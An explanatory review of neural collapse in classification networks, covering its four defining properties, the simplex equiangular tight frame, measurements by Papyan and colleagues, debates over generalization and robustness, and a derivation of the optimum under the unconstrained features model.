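# Neural collapse: how far a geometry of learned representations has been derived from training

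## What is neural collapse, and what would it mean to derive it?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in the last layer of neural networks that sort inputs into classes. If training continues long after the network classifies every training example correctly, the vectors it computes for examples of the same class converge to a single point, while the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after finding it in image classifiers. The final shape can be written in one line, which is unusual for anything found inside a neural network, so theorists have tried to show that it follows from the way networks are trained. How far they have succeeded depends on what counts as a derivation and on how much of a real network their mathematical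 models include.

### The classifier and its training

A classification network takes an input x, say an image, and returns one score for each of K classes. It has two parts. All the layers but the last compute a list of d numbers, h(x), the last-layer features of the input. The last layer is linear: it multiplies the features by a matrix W with K rows and d columns, the classifier, and adds a vector b of K constants, the biases. The resulting scores are the logits,

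z = W h(x) + b,

and the network's prediction is the class with the largest logit. Each row of W works as a template for one class: the better h(x) lines up with row w_k, the higher the score of class k.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. The usual choice starts from the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum so that they become probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on an example of class k is then the negative logarithm of the probability for the right class:

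−log( exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ).

This loss is never exactly zero. A network that gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 60% already predicts correctly, but its loss on that example is about 0.51; at 99% the loss is about 0.01. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss after the training error (the share of training examples the network gets wrong) has reached zero. Papyan and colleagues call training after that point the terminal phase.

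One way to reduce the loss in the terminal phase is to multiply all the logits by an ever larger constant, which drives the loss to zero without changing any prediction. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the theory, points out that without a limit on scale there are infinitely many ways to drive the loss toward zero, so the search for the minimum needs some bound on the size of the solution. Weight decay provides one by adding to the loss a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a small positive constant.

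Gradient descent is the procedure that does the reducing. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to all the weights θ and moves a small step η against it. With weight decay the step becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η ∇L(θ),

so every step shrinks the weights slightly before the loss pushes them anywhere. In practice engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent). Theorists often go the other way and let the step size tend to zero, which turns the procedure into a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This is gradient flow, and it is easier to prove things about.

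Many proofs also replace cross-entropy with the mean squared error, so it matters which loss a theorem uses. For the mean squared error, the target y for an example of class k is a vector with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere, and the loss is half the squared distance between the logits and y. This loss reaches zero at finite logits, when they equal the targets. The loss for a whole dataset can also be written as a single matrix expression, which simplifies the algebra.

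### The four properties

Suppose each class has n training examples, and let h_{k,i} be the feature vector of the i-th example of class k. Let μ_k be the average of these vectors over class k, and μ_G the average over all examples. The positions of the classes relative to each other are what matter, so "class mean" will usually refer to the centered vector μ_k − μ_G. Let M be the d × K matrix whose columns are the K centered means.

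Two covariance matrices separate the spread inside classes from the spread between them:

- within-class covariance: Σ_W = average over k and i of (h_{k,i} − μ_k)(h_{k,i} − μ_k)ᵀ
- between-class covariance: Σ_B = average over k of (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ

Their sum is the total covariance of the features. In this notation, the definition by Papyan and colleagues has four parts. The arrows mean convergence as training continues.

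- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0. All the examples of a class end up with the same features.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame: the lengths ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two different centered means tends to −1/(K−1).
- NC3, self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Up to scale, the template for each class becomes the mean of that class.
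- NC4, nearest class mean: the class k with the largest ⟨w_k, h⟩ + b_k becomes the class whose mean μ_k is closest to h.

For NC1, Σ_W has to be small relative to Σ_B. Halving every feature vector cuts both to a quarter, so Σ_W can shrink without the classes becoming more tightly clustered relative to the distances between them. NC1 is also only one part of neural collapse. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses collapse as a training target, states that the four properties define it jointly and that one favorable statistic does not establish it.

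Papers also label the properties differently. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses NC4 for a measurement of the bias vector. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) lists only three properties, omitting the nearest-mean rule.

### The simplex equiangular tight frame

The shape in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. It consists of K vectors of equal length, with the same angle between every pair and that angle as wide as possible. "Equiangular" refers to the equal angles, and "tight frame" means that the vectors cover all directions of the space they span equally well. A simplex generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron to any number of corners, and the K vectors point from its center to its corners.

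The simplex has the lowest cosine that every pair of K vectors can share, −1/(K−1), however many dimensions are available. Take K unit vectors and let c be the average cosine over all pairs. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c, because each vector contributes one and each ordered pair contributes its cosine. A squared length cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1), with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero.

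For K = 3 the cosine is −1/2, and the vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). For K = 10 the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. For K = 1000 the angle is about 90.06 degrees, so with many classes a simplex is hard to distinguish from a set of perpendicular vectors.

The three vectors here span only two dimensions, and in general K vectors span K−1. They cannot span more because they sum to zero, which makes each one minus the sum of the others. Their inner products form the matrix K/(K−1) · (I − 11ᵀ/K), where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of all ones. This matrix sends the all-ones vector to zero and multiplies everything perpendicular to it by K/(K−1), so its rank is K−1. The rank of a matrix of inner products equals the number of dimensions the vectors span, so they span exactly K−1.

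The literature is slightly inconsistent on this point. The standard formula for the frame is

√(K/(K−1)) · U (I − 11ᵀ/K),

with U a d-by-K matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length one. Such a U exists only if d is at least K, and Zhu and colleagues accordingly assume d ≥ K. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025), which carries the idea over to reinforcement learning, uses the same formula but asks only for d ≥ K−1, which is the right condition for the shape though not for the formula. The factor U also shows what no derivation can pin down. Rotating all the features and the classifier together changes no logit and no squared length, so the theory can fix the angles between classes but never the direction in which any one class points.

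Centering changes the geometry of the class means. Many networks end their feature computation with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Vectors without negative entries cannot have negative cosines, so the raw class means of such a network cannot form a simplex equiangular tight frame. They can be perpendicular, though, and Min and colleagues note that subtracting the global mean from perpendicular vectors of equal length produces this frame. A paper that reports "orthogonal class means" may therefore be describing the same collapse before centering.

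### Describing a geometry and deriving it

Measuring the angles in a few hundred trained networks can give a very reliable description of their geometry, but it doesn't cover networks nobody has measured or show what would happen with unequal classes or too few dimensions for a simplex. A derivation deduces the geometry from the loss, the penalty and the learning rule. If one of the assumptions changes, we can work out the new geometry without training a network.

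Descriptions of learned geometry are far more common than derivations of it. According to the lay summary of *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*, researchers had found that language models lay out calendar time and geographic space as curved lines and sheets, "though we did not understand why". The paper offers an explanation based on the statistics of text. Chaudhari writes in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* that how such structures emerge during training is still poorly understood.

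There is good reason to expect more than this. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that the equations governing training are fully explicit, since engineers wrote them, and that the difficulty lies in their complexity. They also say that a theory should start from a first-principles description of training, and that any assumptions it makes about weights or dynamics should eventually be explained. Few results on neural collapse fully meet this demanding standard, so it helps to grade them by how much they assume without explanation.

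### Four grades of derivation

Grade one is a proof that some of the four properties imply others. Papyan and colleagues gave one alongside the original observations. They started from Webb and Lowe's 1990 formula for the best linear classifier on fixed features under mean squared error, W = (1/K) Mᵀ Σ_T⁺, where Σ_T is the total covariance and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse (an inverse that ignores directions in which the matrix is zero). If NC1 holds, the within-class part of Σ_T vanishes, leaving Σ_B = MMᵀ/K, and the formula reduces to W = M⁺. If NC2 also holds, M stretches all K−1 of its directions equally, so its pseudo-inverse is a multiple of its transpose. W is therefore proportional to Mᵀ, which is NC3.

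NC4 follows in one more step. With the optimal biases, the score of class k is the inner product of μ_k − μ_G with h − μ_G, up to a positive factor and a constant. The squared distance from h to μ_k is ‖h − μ_G‖² minus twice that inner product plus ‖μ_k − μ_G‖². The first term is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is the last, so the class with the highest score is the one whose mean is nearest to h. The same conclusion holds for cross-entropy by a companion theorem.

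This leaves only NC1 and NC2 to derive, since together they imply NC3 and NC4, but it doesn't explain why features collapse in the first place. Papyan and colleagues went somewhat further with a coding argument. An ideal designer places K class means inside a ball of radius one, and a little random noise then disturbs each feature vector. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the remaining errors come from confusing the two closest means, so the designer should push the closest pair as far apart as possible, and the unique solution is a simplex equiangular tight frame. However, the argument assumes that within-class variability has nearly vanished, and it doesn't model training. The paper leaves to future research how gradient descent reaches the ideal designer's solution.

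The remaining grades do concern training, and a problem with just two numbers is enough to tell them apart. Let w be a single classifier weight and h a single feature, with target 1 and a penalty λ between 0 and 1:

½(wh − 1)² + (λ/2)(w² + h²).

Grade two is a proof that the geometry is the global minimum of the objective. In the toy problem, the minimum is at w = h = √(1−λ), or the same values with both signs reversed. The penalty makes the weight and feature equal, which is a small version of NC3. Without it, at λ = 0, any pair with wh = 1 minimizes the objective. For actual classifiers, Zhu and colleagues analyze a simplified problem that treats each example's feature vector as a free variable. They prove that with balanced classes and d ≥ K, every global minimum has collapsed features and a simplex. They add that this alone does not explain why training finds the minimum. The objective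 is not convex, meaning it is not shaped like a single bowl, so descent could stop somewhere else.

Grade three rules out the other stopping places. The toy objective has one other stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at w = h = 0. The surface there curves downward along the line w = h, with curvature λ − 1, so any small push along that line leads away from the point. A stationary point with a direction of downward curvature is called a strict saddle. Zhu and colleagues show that in their simplified problem, now with d larger than K, every stationary point other than the global minima is a strict saddle. Earlier general results then guarantee that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids the saddles. Such a proof covers many training methods, but it does not by itself establish how long the descent takes or what the features look like on the way.

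A grade-four result describes the training path itself. In the toy problem under gradient flow, the difference w² − h² shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt), so the weight and feature approach equal size at a known rate. A start with w exactly equal to −h converges to the saddle at zero, and every other start converges to a minimum. Results of this kind are the hardest to get for classifiers. In 2025, Min and colleagues still described how training a network leads to collapse as underexplored.

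A result of any grade can apply to a simplified model or to a real network, and this difference matters as much as the grade. A model that treats features as free variables leaves out the inputs and all the earlier layers. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, object that such a model accounts for the data only through a penalty on the size of the features, which is far from training a network end to end. Their own theorem is a grade-four result for a class of real deep networks, but they prove only NC1 for the whole course of gradient descent. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) makes a grade-two claim about widely used architectures.

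Results from different cells of this grid cannot simply be combined. A proof that gradient flow collapses free features does not show that any setting of a transformer's weights could produce those features from its inputs. Even if another proof shows that collapse is optimal for the transformer, training may never reach it.

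## How was the collapse measured, and what do the measurements show?

The first evidence for neural collapse came from a survey of image classifiers, in which Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three architecture families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets. The datasets ranged in difficulty from MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits, to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs. The other five were FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images, which was only 600 for ImageNet.

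The training recipe was mostly conventional. It used stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, so each step carries over nine tenths of the previous one, and weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ (10⁻⁴ for ImageNet). Training ran for 350 epochs, or passes through the data (300 for ImageNet). The recipe omitted dropout, which randomly switches off units, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, although both are common.

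For each pair of dataset and architecture, Papyan and colleagues tried 10 or 25 learning rates (step sizes) and kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch. The published curves therefore show 21 well-tuned networks of the 480 and do not show how far badly tuned ones collapse. The curves mark the start of the terminal phase at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabeled images sometimes keep a network from reaching 100%.

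### The six measures

At intervals during training, Papyan and colleagues computed six quantities, each of which goes to zero if the collapse is complete:

- Equal lengths (NC2): the standard deviation of the lengths ‖μ_k − μ_G‖, divided by their average.
- Equal angles (NC2): the standard deviation, over all pairs of classes, of the cosine between their centered means.
- Widest angles (NC2): the average over all pairs of |cosine + 1/(K−1)|.
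- Self-duality (NC3): the squared distance between Wᵀ and M, after scaling each to norm one.
- Variability (NC1): the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺, divided by K.
- Nearest mean (NC4): the share of test images on which the network's prediction differs from the class with the nearest training mean.

They also computed the first three for the rows of the classifier. The quantities fell during training across the datasets and architectures, and kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

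In the variability measure, multiplying by the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B divides the spread within classes by the spread between them, direction by direction, so rescaling all the features does not change its value. Suppose the class means form a simplex with vectors of length r, and let s be the typical distance of an example from its class mean, counting only directions that the means span. The measure then equals (s²/r²)(K−1)/K. With ten classes, a value of 0.01 means that s is about a tenth of r. Spread in directions that the means do not span does not affect the measure, because the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B is zero there.

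### The centering identity

Measuring the angles is easier to get wrong. Checking whether the average cosine over all pairs of classes is close to −1/(K−1) is a poor test, because almost any arrangement of class means passes it. Subtracting the global mean makes the centered means sum to zero. By the calculation in the previous section, equally long vectors that sum to zero have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K−1), whatever the network has learned.

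Vectors can have the same average cosine as a simplex without forming one. Four vectors in a plane that point to the corners of a square have four perpendicular pairs, with cosine 0, and two opposite pairs, with cosine −1. The average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. In the single-author preprint *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) states the identity behind this match and withdraws his earlier evidence for a simplex because of it. He suspects that other published readings have the same flaw.

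The 2020 measurements by Papyan and colleagues can distinguish a square from a tetrahedron. For the square, the standard deviation of the cosines is 0.47 and their average absolute deviation from −1/3 is 0.44, while both are zero for the tetrahedron. The team took absolute values before averaging, so deviations in opposite directions could not cancel. The two angle measures do overlap for the class means, because when centered means have equal lengths, equal angles between them are automatically the widest possible.

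A small value on the third measure is much weaker evidence of a simplex on ImageNet than on CIFAR10. The last layer of ResNet152, the network used for ImageNet, has 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The target cosine for ImageNet's 1,000 classes is −0.001, so even randomly placed class means would give a value of about 0.02.

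### Which measures are independent evidence

The theorem from the previous section, that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 for the best least-squares classifier, doesn't quite fit these experiments, because the networks minimized cross-entropy. A companion theorem covers cross-entropy, and its short proof builds on a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues. They showed that if the features are fixed and a linear classifier can separate them, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the classifier toward the max-margin solution, which is the W with the smallest total squared length for which the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class on every example.

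Now assume NC1 and NC2, and write v_k for the centered mean of class k. Each class is a single point, so the conditions become ⟨w_k − w_j, v_k⟩ ≥ 1 for every pair of different classes. Adding all K(K−1) of them, and using the fact that the v_k sum to zero, gives

Σ_k ⟨w_k, v_k⟩ ≥ K − 1.

The shortest W that satisfies this single inequality has every w_k proportional to v_k, with the same factor for all classes. Because the v_k form a simplex, this W also meets each of the original conditions with equality. It is therefore the max-margin classifier, which proves NC3. NC4 follows as before.

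The fourth and sixth measures therefore mostly check whether the classifier has come close to the best one for its features. The independent evidence comes from the measures of NC1 and NC2, two properties that the theorem assumes without explaining.

### How close to zero the values get

Collapse is defined as a limit, but training is finite, and in practice the measures often level off at a small positive value. Researchers must then decide whether that value is small enough to count as collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer (an image network built from the attention layers that language models use) reached an NC1 value below 0.05 on MNIST after 400 to 420 epochs. It then leveled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and had not fallen below 0.01 by epoch 800. The paper counts this as collapse under a relaxed criterion. The result extends the observation to a newer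 architecture, but a small network trained on handwritten digits is very different from the image models now in use.

The small variation that remains within classes can carry information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs and trained a network on the five resulting labels until convergence. The features appeared to have collapsed to five points, but a clustering algorithm that used no labels could recover the original ten classes from the remaining variation. The features retained information about the inputs that the training labels did not contain, so the labels alone do not fully describe them.

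### Training data and new data

All the measures so far, except the sixth, concern images the network has trained on. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether new images collapse too, and they found that the question needs more careful definitions. They considered only NC1. Train collapse means that, as training time goes to infinity, all training examples of a class converge to one point. For test data they gave two versions, both of which must hold for every size of training set:

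- Weak test collapse: each new input converges to one of K points, possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: each new input converges to the point of its best possible label.

Real networks cannot be expected to show strong test collapse, because it would require even a network trained on only ten examples to classify all new inputs as accurately as the data permit. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but a network could satisfy it and still assign inputs to classes at random.

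Hui and colleagues then trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each. They divided the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. Unlike the trace formula, this ratio includes the spread in every direction. The ratio usually became very small on the training data, though not in every case on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, and it never became negligible on the test data.

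Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more data, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly. However, they measured after a finite training time, and they expect that with unlimited training the spread on the training data would vanish for every dataset size. Overall, they conclude that neural collapse is primarily about optimization and only loosely connected to generalization, which is performance on new data.

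Kothapalli disputes how sharp the contrast is. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold below which features count as collapsed, and he notes that the test value Hui and colleagues report for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is about the same as the training value of a ResNet152 on ImageNet, so one could call both collapsed or neither. He also compares their results with a theorem by Galanti, György and Hutter, which bounds the spread on new data by the spread on the training data plus terms that shrink as each class gains examples. In the experiments behind that theorem, the test spread was still roughly ten times the training spread.

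These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hui and colleagues fix the amount of data and let training time grow, while the theorem lets the amount of data grow. Both sides find that test images cluster less well than training images, and that more data improves their clustering. The definition by Hui and colleagues seems more useful for asking what training does to a network with a given dataset, and their negative result holds under that definition. Papyan and colleagues did, however, measure the nearest-mean property on test images, and found that the disagreement between the network's choice and the nearest class mean tended to zero. This can happen even when clustering is weak, because a new image can lie far from every class mean and still be nearest to the mean of the class the network chooses.

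Collapse can be a drawback when the features are used for another task. Suppose a network learns only to tell animals from objects, and maps every input to one of two points. If each group contains five of the ten original classes, no classifier on top of those features could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten classes, because each point would stand for five of them. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training on merged classes, saving the network at several stages, and retraining each saved copy on the finer classes. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the copies with tighter training clusters did worse on the finer task. Kothapalli's review reports mixed evidence. Pretraining on more classes helped when the new classes came from the same dataset, but ImageNet networks with more collapse transferred less well to different datasets.

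### Does collapse improve accuracy?

Papyan and colleagues claimed that collapse improves generalization, robustness and interpretability. For generalization, they compared test accuracy at the first epoch where training error reached zero with test accuracy at the last epoch. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
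| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

The median gain is 0.35 points and the mean is 0.50. Eighteen of the 21 networks improved, but two of the three exceptions are on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, and the third is on CIFAR100. The comparison slightly favors the last epoch, because Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate that performed best there. It also cannot show that collapse caused the gains. For instance, the learning rate dropped tenfold twice during each run, and any drop after zero error could have raised accuracy by itself.

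*A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers a mechanism for the gains. It proves an upper bound on test error in which one term depends on training mistakes and the others shrink as the margins between classes grow. Once training error reaches zero, the first term vanishes, but further training still widens the margins and so reduces the bound. However, reducing this bound does not guarantee fewer test errors. In the paper's experiments, networks that had learned the same frame in different rotations, or with the classes assigned to different vectors, all fit the training data but differed considerably on test data. Because the collapsed features had the same shape in all these networks, their shape cannot account for the difference.

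Collapse is not sufficient for good test accuracy. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that networks also collapse when the training labels are random. With random labels, there is nothing to generalize. Kothapalli describes networks that all collapsed on the training data but had different test accuracy depending on the optimizer.

Collapse does not appear to be necessary for generalization either. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that kept the classes of CIFAR-10 spread out during training, and test accuracy was as high as without it. They also trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks can memorize the training set long before they do well on new examples. The classes began to cluster while the network was memorizing, before it generalized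 at all. Their measure compares the spread within classes to the distances between class means and leaves out the angles, so these results are evidence about NC1 more than about the simplex. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports a consistent result. A quantity meant to track generalization followed nearly the same course in a ResNet-18 with collapse suppressed as in an ordinary one, although the two networks had training sets of different sizes.

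A plausible reason that collapse and low test error so often occur together is that favorable data produce both, without either having to cause the other. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind for a simplified network trained in two stages. If a linear boundary can separate the classes with a wide enough margin, training leads both to approximate NC1 and to a test error that shrinks at a rate of about log(n)/√n as the total number of examples, n, grows.

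### Does collapse improve robustness?

Small, deliberate changes to an image can easily alter a network's prediction. Papyan and colleagues measured the smallest change that did so, as a fraction of the size of the image, on 100 test images per network. This fraction grew during the terminal phase, by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is about ten times the median, which suggests that a few networks account for most of the improvement.

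They had expected some improvement because a simplex stretches all K−1 of its directions equally, so a classifier with that shape does not amplify noise in one direction more than in another. But this argument applies to noise in the features. An attacker changes the image, and the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained VGG and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, then attacked them by altering each pixel of the training images by at most 8/255 of its range. Both the tight clusters and the simplex disappeared. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong class, the features moved almost exactly to that class's mean. Such attacks can reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to zero, so a nearly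 perfect simplex on clean images offers little protection against them.

Su and colleagues also studied networks trained on attacked images to resist them. These networks collapsed too, and clean and attacked images formed the same simplex, though in looser clusters. TRADES, another training method for robustness, produced much less collapse while fitting the training data equally well. The amount of collapse on clean training images is therefore a poor guide to how well a network withstands attack.

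## Why does the lowest loss have this shape?

In measurements, well-trained classifiers tend toward a simplex on their training data. The standard explanation for why the loss favors this shape uses the simplified problem from the first section, in which each training example's feature vector is a free variable. The penalized loss in that problem is lowest at a fully collapsed simplex, and the proof is short enough to give almost in full.

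### Features as free variables

Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced this simplification in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), the same year that Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. They reasoned that a network can fit its whole training set only if its layers can produce a wide range of features for the training examples. Their unconstrained features model assumes that the layers can produce any features for those examples.

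Mixon and colleagues used mean squared error without weight decay. The collapsed arrangement then has zero loss, but so do many others. For any invertible d × d matrix B, replacing W by WB and H by B⁻¹H leaves every logit unchanged, but it can make the simplex lopsided. The minimum alone therefore cannot explain the collapse in their model, so they studied where gradient descent goes when it starts near zero. Kothapalli notes that several other early papers used similar models without this name.

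Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, reached nearly the same model by starting from weight decay. They turned the penalty on all of a full network's weights into two limits, one on the size of the last layer's weights and one on the size of all the earlier weights. The second limit restricts which features the network can produce. Nobody can describe that set of features exactly, so they replaced it with a simple one, the set of all features whose average squared length stays below a constant.

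They admit that this derivation lacks rigor. In partial support of the replacement, they prove that neural collapse does not emerge if the limit uses any power of the feature entries other than the square. This is a weak reason, because it justifies an assumption by the result the assumption produces. A better reason to take the model seriously is that it predicted how networks treat rare classes in unbalanced data, and experiments later confirmed the effect.

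The usual argument for treating features as free variables is overparameterization. Modern networks have so many weights that they can approximate almost any function, so their last-layer features could take almost any values on the training set. Zhu and colleagues rely on this argument and defend the penalty on features separately. If the inputs are bounded, the size of the weights limits the size of the features, so ordinary weight decay also limits the features indirectly. But it doesn't follow from this bound that weight decay acts on the features like a sum-of-squares penalty. They also trained a ResNet18 with the penalty on its features and classifier instead of on all its weights. It collapsed in much the same way, with test accuracy of 99.57% on MNIST and 77.92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.60% and 78.42% when all the weights were penalized.

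### The objective

Take K classes with n training examples each, N = nK in total. The objective that Zhu and colleagues study, without its bias term, is

(1/N) Σ_k Σ_i CE(W h_{k,i}, k) + (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) ‖H‖²,

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and H is the d × N matrix of all the features. Larger logits can lower the first term, but they need a larger W or H, which raises the other two.

The objective is not convex, because W and H enter the loss through their product. We can avoid this difficulty by first choosing the logits Z = WH and then finding which W and H produce them. The derivation below does this in four steps, using the symmetry of the problem. Zhu and colleagues instead prove their theorem with a chain of lower bounds on the cross-entropy, and arrive at the same minimum.

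### Step 1: the cheapest way to produce given logits

Fix the K × N matrix Z. Many pairs W and H have Z as their product, and the objective favors the pair with the smallest penalty. Its cost depends on the singular values of Z. Any matrix has a decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ in which U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is diagonal with positive entries. These entries are the singular values, the factors by which Z stretches its principal directions. Their sum is the nuclear norm, ‖Z‖_*. The smallest possible penalty is

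min over WH = Z of (λ_W/2) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) ‖H‖² = √(λ_W λ_H) ‖Z‖_*.

With single numbers in place of matrices, this is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. If wh = z, then (λ_W/2)w² + (λ_H/2)h² is at least √(λ_W λ_H) |z|, with equality when λ_W w² = λ_H h². For matrices, ‖Z‖_* equals the trace of UᵀWHV, which is at most ‖W‖ ‖H‖, and the same inequality finishes the argument. The following pair reaches the bound:

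W = (λ_H/λ_W)^¼ U Σ^½ Rᵀ and H = (λ_W/λ_H)^¼ R Σ^½ Vᵀ.

Here R is any matrix with d rows and perpendicular columns of length one. It places the arrangement in feature space, which requires d to be at least the rank of Z.

In this lowest-penalty pair, the classifier and the features use the same directions and stretch them in the same proportions, so that λ_W WᵀW = λ_H HHᵀ. NC3, the alignment of the classifier with the class means, comes from this balance.

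### Step 2: examples of the same class

The remaining problem is to minimize the average cross-entropy plus √(λ_W λ_H) ‖Z‖_* over Z alone. Both terms are convex, so the objective at an average of several choices of Z is never higher than the average of the objective at those choices. If d is at least K, Z can be any matrix of this size, so the whole problem is convex.

Swapping the columns of Z that belong to two examples of the same class changes neither the average loss nor the singular values. Averaging any minimizer over all such swaps therefore gives another minimizer, in which all examples of the same class have the same logits. They also have the same features, which is NC1, because for a given W there is only one shortest vector h with Wh = z, and any longer one would have a larger penalty.

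A more direct argument shows how little NC1 requires. Hold W at its optimal value. Each example of class k then has its own small problem, to minimize over h

(1/N) CE(Wh, k) + (λ_H/2) ‖h‖².

The squared length makes this problem strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution. The problem is identical for every example of class k, so they all have the same solution. This argument holds for any convex loss and for classes of any size, because nothing in the model distinguishes two images of the same class. NC1 is therefore nearly an assumption of the model.

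### Step 3: the classes themselves

After step 2, we only need to know a K × K matrix A, whose column k holds the logits for class k. Renaming the classes permutes the rows and columns of A in the same way. Because all classes have the same number of examples, this changes neither the loss nor the nuclear norm. Averaging over all K! renamings gives a minimizer in which the diagonal entries are equal to each other, and so are the off-diagonal entries.

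The softmax function ignores any constant added to all K logits, but such a constant does add to the nuclear norm. At the minimum, therefore, each column of A sums to zero. The only matrices left are

A = a (I − 11ᵀ/K),

with a single unknown number a, which cannot be negative at the minimum. The correct class has logit a(K−1)/K and every other class has −a/K, so a is the margin between them.

Averaging proves only that some minimizer has this form. There are no other minimizers, because cross-entropy is strictly convex among logits that sum to zero. If two different choices of Z both reached the minimum, their average would have a lower loss than either.

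The properties of W and H now follow from step 1. Because A is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, it has the same singular vectors on both sides, and the cheapest factors satisfy

h_{k,i} = √(λ_W/(n λ_H)) w_k.

Each feature vector is a fixed multiple of the classifier row for its class, which is NC3. The entries of A are the inner products of classifier rows with features, so up to scale they are also the inner products between the class features. These inner products form a multiple of the matrix I − 11ᵀ/K, so the class features form a simplex, which is NC2. NC4 follows from the other three as before.

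The optimal arrangement needs only K−1 dimensions, even though step 2 used K of them to make the problem convex.

### Step 4: the size of the margin

Only a is still unknown. The matrix I − 11ᵀ/K has K−1 singular values equal to one and a single zero, and repeating each column n times multiplies them by √n. The nuclear norm of Z is therefore √n (K−1) a. With c = √(n λ_W λ_H), the whole objective becomes

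ln(1 + (K−1) e^(−a)) + c (K−1) a.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(e^a + K − 1) = c, and so

a = ln(1/c − K + 1).

The left side of the first equation is the softmax probability of each wrong class, so at the minimum every wrong class has probability c and the correct class has probability 1 − (K−1)c. This holds only if c is below 1/K. When c is 1/K or more, the best margin, W and H are all zero, and every class has probability 1/K.

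The two penalties and the number of examples enter only through c, and c affects only the size of the logits. As long as c is below 1/K, the angles between classes don't depend on how strong the penalties are.

### An example with four classes

Let K = 4 and n = 100, and set both penalties to 0.001. Then c = √100 × 0.001 = 0.01 and a = ln 97 = 4.57. The correct class gets probability 0.97 and each wrong class 0.01. The rows of W have length 5.86, and the features point in the same directions but are one tenth as long.

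The previous section compared a tetrahedron with a square, two arrangements that have the same average cosine. The objective has different values for the two. For each arrangement, the table uses the best scale and the W and H with the smallest penalty.

| Arrangement of the four classes | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron (the simplex) | 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
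| Square | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.156 | 0.196 |
| Four perpendicular vectors | 0.96 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.212 |
| All features zero | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

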